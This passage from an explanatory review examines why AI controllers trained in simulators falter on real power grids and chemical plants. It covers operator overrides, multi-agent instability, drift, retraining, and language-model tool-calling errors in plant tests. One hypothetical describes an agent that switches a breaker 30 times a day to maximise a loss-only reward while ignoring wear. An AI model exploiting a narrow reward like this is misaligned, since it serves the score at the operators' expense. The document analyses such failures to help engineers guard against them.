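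The main measure was mean weighted tardiness, the average time by which jobs missed their due dates, with more weight on important jobs. Jobs that finished early counted as zero.

| Observation lag | Lags shorter than the decision window | Tardiness without the layer | Tardiness with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 0.3) | 100% | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| Medium (0.1 to 1.5) | 54% | 11.21 | 6.43 |
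| High (0.5 to 3.0) | 14% | 13.69 | 13.07 |

The percentages follow from the lag ranges, since every lag within a range was equally likely. The layer cut tardiness by 91% at low lag, 43% at medium lag and 5% at high lag. It can cancel a decision only if news of a problem arrives before the commitment, which rarely happens at high lag. Without the layer, tardiness was similar at all three settings because the scheduler did not use any information that arrived after it made its choice.

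At medium lag, adding the layer reduced the number of decisions that could not be carried out from about 62 to 49 per run, with roughly 250 jobs arriving in each run. It eliminated the failures whose obstacle was already visible at the time of commitment, which had numbered about 16 per run. The total fell by only 13, probably because some replacement decisions ran into obstacles that were still hidden.

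Throughput stayed the same, which Hoss and Klarmann take as a sign that the extra checks did not reduce capacity. But the test could hardly have shown a reduction, because the machine was busy only about 70% of the time (arrivals averaged 8 time units apart and processing took 5.5) and could make up for short interruptions. On a machine that was always busy, repeated decisions might reduce output.

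The experiment is narrower than the title suggests. It used one simulated machine and two fixed rules, with no trained policy, so it did not measure a sim-to-real gap. Hoss and Klarmann chose this set-up to separate the effect of the layer from the quality of the scheduling. They describe it as a proof of concept and plan to connect the layer to physical equipment. They expect the main difficulty in scaling up to be keeping the layer's snapshots consistent across several machines. The comparison also favoured the layer, because the alternative committed decisions even when a conflict had become visible. In a substation, interlocks and permission checks would stop many such commands anyway, so the layer would mainly save the time lost on refused commands and let the agent choose again sooner.

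The result at high lag is probably the most useful one for control rooms. A final check before commitment misses only changes that have not yet been reported. If every report takes ten seconds to arrive, the check misses changes from the last ten seconds, whether the agent deliberated for one second or a minute. The check therefore helps most when the agent decides slowly and reports arrive quickly. For an RL policy that decides in three milliseconds, almost no new reports can arrive during the decision, so only faster reporting would reduce stale commands.

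The four-part record is useful at any lag, and a grid company could fill in much of it from existing messages. IEC 61850's reason codes distinguish a refusal by the switching hierarchy from a switch that stopped halfway. With DNP3, the physical outcome would have to come from later position reports. In the simulation, the layer could assign every failure to a category because the program had created the obstacles. Hoss and Klarmann acknowledge that finer categories may need more instruments and integration work on real equipment. They also plan to train policies on these records, which would let an agent learn from refusals and human overrides that an ordinary log stores as generic disturbances.

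## People, other controllers and later changes to the system

An agent trained in a simulator that exactly reproduces a grid's physics, data and command system can still do worse in the control room. The simulator contains no operators who might reject the agent's actions, it usually treats neighbouring grids as fixed, and it represents the grid as it was when engineers built the model.

### What a reward for low losses leaves out

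In the invented grid from earlier, a coupler joins the two busbars of the substation Middle, with a town on one and a wind farm on the other. Suppose an agent earns reward only for keeping energy losses low. In weak wind the grid loses 3.0 MW with the coupler closed and 3.2 MW with it open, and in strong wind these losses are reversed. On a gusty day the wind changes between weak and strong 30 times, so the agent operates the coupler 30 times to earn the highest possible reward. If the wind is strong for half the day, this saves 0.2 MW for twelve hours compared with leaving the coupler closed, a total of 2.4 MWh, worth €144 at €60 per MWh.

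The reward omits wear on the breaker. If the breaker needs a €60,000 overhaul after 10,000 operations, each operation costs €6. The day's switching then costs €180, €36 more than it saves. Engineers can correct this by subtracting €6 per operation from the reward. Opening the coupler and closing it again then costs €12, the same amount that one hour of lower losses saves, so a retrained agent would open it only when it expects strong wind for more than an hour.

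Other drawbacks of an operation are harder to quantify. An operator needs a few minutes to check and record each one, so 30 operations would take up much of a shift. A maintenance crew may have phoned to ask that nobody touch the coupler that afternoon, but the agent's data won't show the request unless somebody also tags the coupler in the control system. The operators may also keep the coupler closed whenever they expect thunderstorms, an unwritten habit that dates from an old incident. They would then reject most of the agent's proposals, even though the agent has the best possible score.

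Grid companies have started to write such habits down. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed proposed topologies to European grid operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints, including few switching actions, safe voltage angles and coordination with neighbouring grids.

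The Dutch operator TenneT judges a day's switching plan by four measures, which Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, used as objectives:

- the highest loading of any line if any single element fails
- the largest number of couplers open at once
- the number of times the topology changes
- the hours spent away from the reference topology, in which all couplers are closed

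On one congested day, a line would have reached 144% of its limit without intervention. The algorithm found 83 distinct best trade-offs for that day. One plan cut the highest loading to about 80%, but it needed three open couplers and five topology changes, and the grid never returned to its reference topology. Other plans kept the loading below 100% with a single change. An agent rewarded only for low loading would choose the 80% plan.

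TenneT's fifth objective is to use as few busbar operations as possible when moving from one topology to the next, but this algorithm cannot handle it. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training a fast agent to imitate the algorithm's plans, but such an agent probably wouldn't account for this objective either.

The plan that scores best is sometimes hardly better than a much simpler one. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes an optimiser that planners at two European grid operators are evaluating. In one test case, overloads totalled 2,637 MW. The best plan reduced this to 905 MW by disconnecting two lines or transformers and splitting two substations, while a plan with only the two disconnections reached 918 MW. The researchers expect operators to prefer the simpler plan, because the 13 MW difference barely exceeds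 a typical forecast error and every extra switching action adds risk. They also found it difficult to quantify all these considerations, so the optimiser offers a range of plans for a person to choose from.

### What an override does to a plan

Rejecting one action can make the others ineffective or harmful. In a second test case from the same work, no single split or disconnection helped, but two splits together cut the overloads from 1,269 to 163 MW. An operator who approved one split and rejected the other could leave the grid worse off than before. Engineers can present such actions to the operator as one package. Blocking actions at random during training, as for refused commands, would also give the agent practice with plans that are only partly carried out.

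Engineers need to find out why operators override the agent. An operator may know about a maintenance crew that the agent has not accounted for, may distrust a plan that would have worked, or may prefer the usual way of doing things. Only the first reason clearly calls for correcting the agent. If engineers train the agent to avoid every override, it will learn the operators' habits along with their knowledge and lose some of the intended improvement.

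Operators find some unfamiliar plans acceptable. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), a collaboration with the German transmission operators, evaluated an optimiser on 71 past days. The optimiser's solutions included line switching and changes within substations, and an initial assessment found all of them operationally plausible. However, the model omits some operational constraints, and approving a plan for a past day carries no risk. The researchers still want a person to check the results.

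### How operators work with recommendations

TenneT has used a tool that recommends switching plans for a region with nine controllable substations. The tool is an optimiser, not a trained policy, but operators still have to judge a machine's proposals. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, reports that relatively simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. The method can select 20 to 30 plans for each day. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, so a new set every day risked overloading them. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist, which the developers update about once a month after going through the new plans with the operators.

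Planners also have little time. Those in Germany have about 45 minutes for this stage and those in Belgium aim for less than 30, so Westerbeck and colleagues designed their optimiser to finish within 15 minutes. A slower tool might find a better plan but leave planners no time to check it. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on observation in TenneT's control room, describes operators who already have to compare information across many separate systems. GridOptions gives them recommendations but cannot use their feedback.

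AI4REALNET, a European research project on grids, railways and air traffic, aims to measure such effects systematically. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. In a February 2026 presentation in *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Bessa (2026), says the partners will combine the software components at the French operator RTE in April 2026 and the project will run until March 2027. Neither document gives acceptance rates, workload scores or error counts from operators.

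*Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four kinds of support for people handling abnormal situations in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some measures of their behaviour, taken from data that a plant's control system can log anyway, helped predict whether they would respond correctly to an alarm. Such measures could show when operators are struggling without interrupting them with questionnaires. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, includes a process-plant experiment by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2025) with 47 participants and a support system based on reinforcement learning. Alongside questionnaires, the experiment used smartwatches and eye tracking, which can reveal strain that people do not report.

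An acceptance rate means little by itself. Two control rooms that each receive 900 good and 100 bad recommendations could both accept 900, but one may have accepted only the good ones while the other accepted 800 good ones and all 100 bad ones.

| | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Good ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room A | 880 | 20 | 20 |
| Control room B | 810 | 90 | 90 |

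Operators may catch most of an agent's mistakes, or they may accept nine out of ten recommendations regardless of quality, in which case their approval adds no safety. To find out which, researchers have to include some recommendations that they know to be bad, which they can do in a simulator but not on a live grid.

Experts can also assess the agent itself as they would a colleague. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) have instructors assess agents using the certified simulator course that trainee controllers take in Britain. An instructor may notice a safe instruction that no controller would give, which a score based on the distance between aircraft would not detect.

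### When neighbouring operators also use AI

A grid responds differently to the same action if the people running other parts of it change their behaviour. Write $b$ for the neighbours' action and $\pi_N$ for the policy by which they choose it. The agent then faces the transition probabilities

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_N(b \mid s)\, P_{\text{grid}}(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

Even if the simulator has $P_{\text{grid}}$ exactly right, its predictions become wrong when $\pi_N$ changes.

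For example, suppose generation exceeds load by $x$ MW, and each of $n$ agents removes a fraction $k$ of the surplus at every step without waiting for the others. Then

$$x(t+1) = (1-nk)\,x(t).$$

An agent that trains alone learns $k=1$, as the reactor controller trained without delay did, so it corrects the whole imbalance at each step. If two such agents respond to the same 20 MW surplus, they turn it into a 20 MW shortage, then back into a surplus, and so on. With three, each swing is twice as large as the last. With $n$ agents, the swings die out only if $nk$ is below 2, and no agent can learn this from a simulator in which it is the only one correcting the imbalance.

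Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, found a different way in which several AI users can cause trouble. They adapted a published game in which some operators choose how much power to generate and others, called load aggregators, choose how much load to take on. Everyone pays a heavy penalty if the two totals do not match. At each step the simulation selects one operator, who picks action $a$ with probability

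$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the operator's payoff and a larger $T$ makes the best action more likely. Operators therefore usually choose well but occasionally choose badly.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose any of their possible actions, while those without it could only make small changes to their current action. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. They measured the whole system's welfare on a scale where the best values are close to zero.

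| Operators with AI | What happened to welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 of each type | Rose slowly to about $-1.5 \times 10^4$ |
| 3 of each type | Rose faster, to about $-1.6 \times 10^4$, and stayed fairly stable |
| 6 or more of each type | Rose quickly, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a much worse level, about $-4.5 \times 10^6$ |

The fall began when an operator with AI made a rare, large mistake. The next operator often could not compensate, because a generator can only partly offset an aggregator's error, because limits on its actions kept its response too small, or because it also made a mistake. Operators without AI steadied the system because they could make only small mistakes, which others easily corrected. RAND's popular summary instead attributes the fall to operators without AI struggling to respond to unexpected moves, but the working paper emphasizes the large mistakes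 more.

Tapia and colleagues also tested three other advantages of AI: acting more often, losing the network connection half as often, and choosing the best action more reliably. None of these caused the collapse. When they restricted operators with AI to small changes as well, welfare settled at about $-9.7 \times 10^5$. This avoided the collapse, but welfare was far worse than with a few unrestricted AI users.

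This result comes from a simulation, and "AI" in the main experiment means only a wider choice of actions, not a trained agent. The researchers could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and their model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. Welfare began to fall somewhere between three and six AI users of each type, but given these limits, that range cannot be used to estimate how many a real grid could handle.

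The simulation shows how ordinary testing can miss a problem. Training an agent against fixed neighbours matches the simulation's case with one AI user, where welfare rises and stays high. Twelve companies could each test an agent this way and get a good result, and the problem would appear only after most of them had connected their agents. A field trial with a single agent would miss it too. Engineers can look for such effects by training several agents together, or by letting copies of the agent run the neighbouring grids in some episodes.

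### Drift

Drift is change in the live system after engineers build the simulator or train the policy. In the region that GridOptions covers, cheap land has attracted many solar parks, and generation now dominates the flow patterns operators face. An agent trained before the solar parks arrived would have learned mostly from situations in which power flowed towards the towns. Westerbeck and colleagues say that learned policies suit situations that match their training data.

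The best response depends on the kind of change. Training that covers a whole year can prepare a policy for seasonal changes. Companies know in advance when they will connect a new line, rebuild a substation or update the control software, so they can test the agent before the change takes effect. Wear is harder to notice. If a valve sticks a little more each month, engineers have no obvious date on which to check the policy.

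One way to detect slow change is to compare each measured result with the simulator's prediction and add up the excess error. Let $e_t$ be the size of the error after decision $t$, $m$ an allowance for normal errors and $h$ the alarm threshold. The cumulative-sum test, a standard method in quality control, calculates

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - m)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds $h$. Suppose predictions of a line's flow are normally wrong by about 2 MW, and engineers set $m=3$ and $h=10$. The sum then stays near zero. If wear or a changed network raises the error to 4 MW, the sum grows by 1 at each decision and triggers the alarm at the eleventh, although no single error looked unusual. An error of 14 MW triggers it immediately. A lower threshold detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms.

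Such an alarm shows that the simulator no longer matches the grid, but the policy may still work well. AI4REALNET is developing a component that gives a more direct warning by predicting when an agent is about to fail. The project also works on conformal prediction, which puts a range around each forecast so that a chosen share of the true values, say 90%, falls inside. That share is guaranteed only if new data resemble the data used to set the ranges, so a rise in the number of values outside them is also a sign of drift. If 25 of the last 100 values fell outside instead of about ten, chance would be unlikely to explain it, because the standard deviation would be only about three if the misses were independent.

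The four-part records that Hoss and Klarmann proposed for factories could help locate the cause, although they did not design them for this purpose. More refusals by the control system after a software update point to changed permissions or commands. More physical failures suggest wear. A rise in human overrides is harder to interpret, because operators may have adopted a new practice or lost confidence in the agent. Fewer overrides may not be an improvement, since operators may have stopped checking.

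### Retraining or keeping the same policy

The grid operator in China's Jiangsu province retrained its agents on a schedule, while the Japanese company ENEOS Materials kept the same policy after changes to its chemical plant. A fixed policy gradually becomes outdated, but engineers have tested it and operators know how it behaves. Retraining adapts the policy to new conditions, but it also produces a new controller that may handle familiar situations differently or exploit an error introduced with the updated simulator. If the new training data were recorded while the old agent was in control, they also contain few examples of other actions and their effects.

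A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the monthly cost of an outdated policy starts at zero and grows by $a$ each month, and every retraining costs $c$. With $\tau$ months between retrainings, the average monthly cost is

$$\frac{a\tau}{2} + \frac{c}{\tau},$$

which is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{2c/a}$. Let $a$ be €2,000. Each retraining needs €15,000 of testing and carries a 1% risk that a faulty policy passes the tests and causes €1 million of damage, so $c$ is €25,000. The best interval is then five months, at €10,000 a month. Retraining every month would cost €26,000 a month and retraining once a year about €14,100.

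The risk also accumulates with each retraining. Over ten years, retraining every five months gives a 21% chance that at least one faulty policy gets through, and monthly retraining gives a 70% chance. Better tests lower the risk and shorten the best interval between retrainings, provided they don't cost more than they save.

The model assumes that the policy becomes outdated at a steady rate, but a new substation can make it unsuitable immediately, so engineers should test the policy after every major change, regardless of the schedule. If they retrain it, they can run the new policy in shadow mode while the old one stays in service, and ask operators to review cases where the two differ. Operators can then learn how the new policy behaves before they rely on it, much as TenneT's operators review new switching plans before these are added to the shortlist.

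## Language-model agents that work through software tools

When a grid company adds a substation, an RL policy may need retraining, but a language-model agent may need only a new description of the grid, because that description is part of its input. However, because the agent depends on text, it can fail if a software update renames a program it uses or changes the meaning of one of the program's inputs, even though the grid behaves exactly as before.

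### From an alarm to a tool call

A tool is a program that the agent runs by writing a request in a fixed format. Each tool has a definition with a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the inputs and the type of value each one accepts. Suppose an alarm shows that the line from Middle to South, in the invented grid from earlier, carries 104% of its limit. The agent would work roughly like this:

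1. Software around the language model combines the alarm, the latest line flows, the company's overload procedure and the tool definitions into one text, which becomes the model's input.
2. The model writes a call to the power-flow tool to find out what would happen if the coupler at Middle opened.
3. The software checks the call against the schema. If the tool exists and the inputs have the right types, it runs the solver and adds the result to the text.
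4. The result shows the line at 91% but South's voltage still at 94%, below the limit of 95%. The model writes another call, this time with the coupler open and a higher voltage setpoint at a nearby generator.
5. Once a result meets all the limits, the model writes a recommendation for the operator or, if it has the authority, a call to a tool that sends commands.

Language models answer power-flow questions much more accurately when they can use a solver. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested several models on 150 multiple-choice questions about power flow. Without tools, the models answered 42.7% to 49.3% correctly. When they could write input for a solver, run it and read the output, they answered 97.3% to 100% correctly. The few remaining errors came from misinterpretation during multi-step reasoning, not from the solver.

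The set of tools also limits the effects of an agent's mistakes. *Grid-Orch* (2026) connects a model to a distribution-grid simulator through 36 tools and gives it no other way to run code. Its software also converts some values of the wrong type to the right type. This lets the work continue but can hide careless tool calls, so *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for grid studies, counts such conversions and repeated checks as well as scoring the final report.

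### The four kinds of difference, applied to tools

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap for these agents into observation, action, transition and reward, as Da and colleagues do for RL.

The observation is the text the model receives, which differs from test conditions when an operator makes typing errors, writes in another language or pastes in irrelevant material. The actions are the available tools. A test might offer one power-flow tool, while a control room has three with similar names. The transition is what happens after a tool call. Test tools usually return a complete answer at once, but real services can time out or return only part of a result. The reward differs when a test scores only correctness, because time and money also matter in operation. For example, an agent that runs forty simulations before it finds the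 right switching action would get full marks but might be too slow to relieve an overloaded line.

Liu and colleagues argue that developers are treating these failures as new when robotics already has remedies for them, such as domain randomization. Their paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, and its main evidence is a set of multilingual tests that some of the same researchers published in January 2026.

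### A correct intention and an invalid call

For those tests, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, took English tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling. They translated the users' requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the tools in English. A call counted as correct only if the tool's name, the input names and the input values all matched the expected answer exactly. Liu and colleagues cite these error rates:

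| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

In most of the additional failures, the model interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but copied a word from the user's language into the call. For example, a Dutch operator might ask for the load at "Midden". The model passes "Midden" to the correct tool, but the tool recognises only "Middle" and finds no matching substation.

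Luo and colleagues confirmed this explanation by translating everything except the words the tool required. Several models then made far fewer errors, and some did as well as in English. The results in Igbo also support the explanation. Models have seen much less Igbo than Chinese in training, but they made fewer errors in Igbo because they rarely copied Igbo words into their calls. Their errors in Igbo came more often from misunderstanding the request.

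Telling the models to write values in English, translating requests before the call, and translating values after it helped somewhat, but none of these restored English-level performance. Translation can replace "queen-size bed" with "large bed", which means nearly the same but fails an exact match. Exact matching probably overstates the problem for tools that accept synonyms, but not for tools that require a substation's identifier, which has no synonyms.

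English results are also a poor guide to choosing a model. Granite had the fewest errors in English and GPT-5 nearly the most, but in Chinese GPT-5 did best. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may copy fewer words.

More recent work shows that the right behaviour depends on the tool. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, tested the opposite convention, in which a Spanish request to a food-ordering service needs Spanish values. Training on correct examples fixed much of the problem, and more complex reinforcement learning added little. A model trained this way might do worse with a grid tool that accepts only English names. Translating the tools can also reduce performance. In *SEATauBench* (2026), the mean success rate fell from 68% with English tool definitions to 55% when the definitions were in five languages. Control rooms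 would probably be safer listing the permitted names in the schema, so that the software can reject "Midden" and return the list.

### Renamed tools and failed calls

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made 22 kinds of change to 199 tool-use tasks, basing each kind of change on a reported software fault or an earlier study. They tested 21 models, mostly small open ones.

| What changed | Example | Usual fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
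|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typing errors, rephrased tool descriptions | Under 5 |
| Choice of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 |
| Information for choosing a tool | A misleading name or stated cost | About 40 |
| Response to the first call | A timeout, or an input that is no longer valid | About 30 |

Rephrasing a tool's description did little harm, but its name had a strong effect. Models often picked a tool whose name suggested efficiency even when its description listed a higher cost. In a control room, such a model might prefer a tool called "power flow fast" to the standard one, although the description states that the fast version ignores voltages.

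Larger models did not reliably handle failed calls better. After a failed first call, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell by 37.7 points, compared with 29.3 for the 8B version. The researchers examined 808 such failures from one 3B model. In 53% of them, the model made another incorrect call, typically to the same tool with slightly different inputs. In the rest, it made no further call.

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomization by training a 3B model on tasks with altered wording, tools and tool information, but no failed tool calls. Misleading information reduced this model's performance by 33.1 points, compared with 45.0 for a model trained on clean tasks. The drop from failed calls was also smaller, at 23.1 points instead of 31.5, apparently because the model had become more persistent.

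The benchmark gives full credit for repeating a correct call after an error, a habit that can be dangerous in a control room. Repeating a power-flow calculation is harmless, but repeating a relative command, such as a redispatch order, can apply it twice. An agent that scores better on this benchmark could therefore be worse at sending commands, unless it is trained to treat them differently from calculations.

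Software can repair many malformed tool calls. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed tool inputs, added outdated examples to tool descriptions and introduced similar-looking tools. On two sets of tasks, these changes broke 22 and 45 calls that Qwen3.5-9B had got right. The researchers' software checked each call against the current schema and, if it was invalid, returned the specific errors to the model for another attempt. This recovered 19 of the 22 calls and 33 of the 45 without breaking any correct ones. Asking again without listing the errors helped very little. A repair took 13 seconds on average.

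The similar-looking tools caused most of the losses, so a control room should probably give its agent as few tools as possible. These were general software tools, and the losses may be larger or smaller with grid or plant tools.

### Calls that remain valid but change their effect

Schema checks worked so well in that experiment because 65 of the 67 broken calls were visibly invalid or incomplete. But some software updates change what a call does while leaving it valid. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case with GitHub, a service for storing program code. Two versions of its tool server accept the same call to create a repository, or storage area. If the call does not specify who may see the repository, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that prepares a call for version 1.4 can therefore publish private code if the call reaches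 a server running version 1.3.

In a grid tool, the equivalent might be an optional "mode" input. If the agent omits it, one version of the tool simulates a switching action and another carries it out. Comparing schemas does not always reveal such a change, because a developer can change the program without changing the schema. In the GitHub test, calls that explicitly requested a private repository had the same effect in both versions. A control room could likewise require the agent to fill in every input that affects equipment.

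Agents also have trouble catching wrong results from tools. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models on 15,456 altered tasks and found that changes to the tools' outputs harmed performance most. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. A frozen SCADA reading is one such plausible wrong value.

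### Tests in plant simulators

The strongest published result comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) placed language models above the plant's ordinary control loops. At each decision, the model received a summary of alarms, trends and distances to limits. It could change a setpoint within fixed bounds, switch on a ready-made protective function, run a prepared procedure, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could try an action in a simulator first. Separate software checked each action, and no person had to approve it.

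Alhazmi, of the chemical company SABIC, ran each of 13 scenarios with three patterns of measurement noise. None of the models had been trained specifically for the plant.

| Controller | Runs that stayed within all hard limits (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control loops | 24 |
| Expert-designed advanced control | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
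| GLM-5.2 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |

A fixed table of rules, given the same summary and protective functions, also kept the plant within its limits, so the score alone does not show that the task needed much reasoning. The models were better than the rule table at diagnosis. In the 15 runs where the ordinary loops shut the plant down, Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the cause every time and the rule table only twice, although a run counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses was right.

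Three of the 156 runs with language models ended in an automatic shutdown. In one, the model misdiagnosed a change in the raw materials as a sticking valve. In another, it intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself. In the third, it abandoned a correct diagnosis. The checking software allowed every action in all three runs because each action seemed acceptable by itself.

The summary originally gave the target and measured product grades, but not the difference between them. When the target fell from 54 to 40 mol%, Sonnet-5 did nothing in any of the three runs, and the grade settled 13.6 mol% from the target. Alhazmi then added the difference as a separate field, although it could already be calculated from the other two values. With the simulated physics unchanged, the model brought the grade to within 0.2 mol% of the target in all three runs.

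Sonnet-5 at high effort also stayed within the limits in all 39 runs when Alhazmi removed the checking software. Weaker models need such checks much more. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) gave four small models 20 fault scenarios in a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. GPT-5 nano, deciding as often as every five minutes, reduced this to nine without checks and to five with fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure. When a second call to the same model acted as the judge instead, there were 11 stops, more than with no checks. Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in a somewhat different set-up: 13 stops without checks, seven with fixed rules and 15 with the judge.

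A judge built from the same model may repeat the first call's mistakes, and it also rejected actions that could have helped. Some of the remaining stops were not due to model errors. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single available action that would have prevented the stop.

This test favoured the agents because the simulated plant paused while the model worked. If nobody acts, one pump failure stops the plant after about seven minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm this fault, and an agent may then make four proposals before one passes the checks. A slow model could therefore act too late on a real plant. Alhazmi simulated a three-minute delay before each action, but the Tennessee Eastman plant usually leaves more time to act. In one scenario, it took several hours to shut down under its ordinary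 control loops.

### Grids, reactors and live data

Most tests on power grids involve studies that an engineer would otherwise run by hand. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses failures in 39 scenarios on networks of 14 to 57 buses. The agent can switch lines, adjust generators and cut load, and it runs a power-flow calculation after each attempt. In one example, disconnecting a line pushed two voltages too high, so the agent lowered the generators' setpoints. *Grid-Agent* (2025) similarly tries its plans on a separate copy of the network. *Grid-Mind* (2026) uses eleven tools to study whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to the grid, which is a planning task with no live control.

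In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang and Groll (2026) connected a language model to a commercial chemical process simulator. They found oversimplified answers, calculation errors and technical faults, and concluded that the agent still needs expert oversight.

The nuclear simulators vary widely in realism. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) tests emergency advice in a simplified plant built with a video-game library. *NuHF Claw* (2026) uses a validated simulator of a gas-cooled demonstration reactor and includes the operators' screens. Its software records how operators use these screens, then links each step of a written procedure to the corresponding sequence of screen actions. This restricts the model to sequences that exist in the interface. The game-based test gives little evidence of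 whether an agent could find the right control.

Only one of these tests used live equipment data. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o received 31 measurements from a laboratory rig through the OPC UA industrial interface. The rig showed zero power despite readings of 35.78 volts and 0.72 amperes. The model correctly attributed this to a fully inserted control rod, not a fault, and recommended withdrawing the rod in steps of 5%. The test covered a single start-up scenario, and the model sent no commands. According to Alhazmi, no published study has measured the sim-to-real gap for this kind of language-model control.

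### What laboratories and suppliers are building

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services on AI tools for grid operators. AZoM, a science news site, reports that the two organizations will test scenarios in PNNL's Electricity Infrastructure Operating Center, using a secure cloud system built to the standard of real operations. The tools combine language models with explicit knowledge of subjects such as grid physics to reduce invented answers. Possible uses include planning power shutoffs during wildfires and keeping electricity flowing in a hurricane. PNNL wants the tools to sort information so that a person can decide what to do.

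The work supports the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI in science. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme also funds tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time. The tools that support operators can work in advisory mode, but those that manage operations might eventually need permission to act.

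Emerson, which supplies control systems to power and water plants, has announced five agents for its Ovation system. According to Automation World, they guide control sequences, summarise alarm floods, predict equipment failures, find root causes and spot badly tuned control loops. They run continuously in the background, synchronised with the control system. Some may rely more on conventional data analysis than on language models.

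The authority of these agents differs considerably:

| Agent | Connection | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Alhazmi's agent | Plant simulator | Acts without approval, within fixed limits |
| Vyas and Mercangöz's agent | Plant simulator | Issues up to three commands per decision, but cannot bypass safety systems |
| GPT-4o assistant | Live data from a laboratory rig | Advises |
| PNNL and Amazon tools | Realistic grid operations centre | Help a person decide |
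| Emerson's agents | Plant control system | Monitor and recommend |

Developers are cautious even with simulated control networks. In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues let one agent inspect a simulated reactor network for weaknesses and another propose repairs, but neither can change the network without explicit authorisation.

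### Less dependence on the simulator, more on the tools

A language model that has never trained on a plant simulator cannot have learned to exploit its defects. It also has general knowledge that real batteries lose energy, so it may avoid the trades that an RL policy learns when the simulated battery is lossless. Alhazmi's results support this advantage, since models from three developers handled the same plant with the same instructions. In principle, moving the agent to another plant requires only a new process description, but Alhazmi tested only one plant.

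The simulator can still mislead the agent at run time. If the agent tries each action in a simulator with a lossless battery, it may trust the result over its general knowledge of batteries. Alhazmi's forecasting simulator did not include the actual disturbance, and it sometimes predicted that an action was safe when the action later contributed to a shutdown. Engineers also develop the agent's summaries, instructions and tool definitions on a simulator, so the simulator's omissions can carry over into them. If the simulator never rejects a command, the engineers may not think to tell the agent what a rejection means.

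Using text protects an agent from some interface errors that would make an RL policy fail. When each value has a name and a unit, changing the order of the list should matter little. Engineers can also correct a missing field or a misleading tool name in minutes, without retraining. But they have to notice the problem first, and a tool call that is still valid but now has a different effect produces no error message. A control room should therefore treat the tool definitions and summary format as part of the agent, keep their versions fixed, and repeat its tests whenever they or the model change.

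## Results from plants, grids and laboratories

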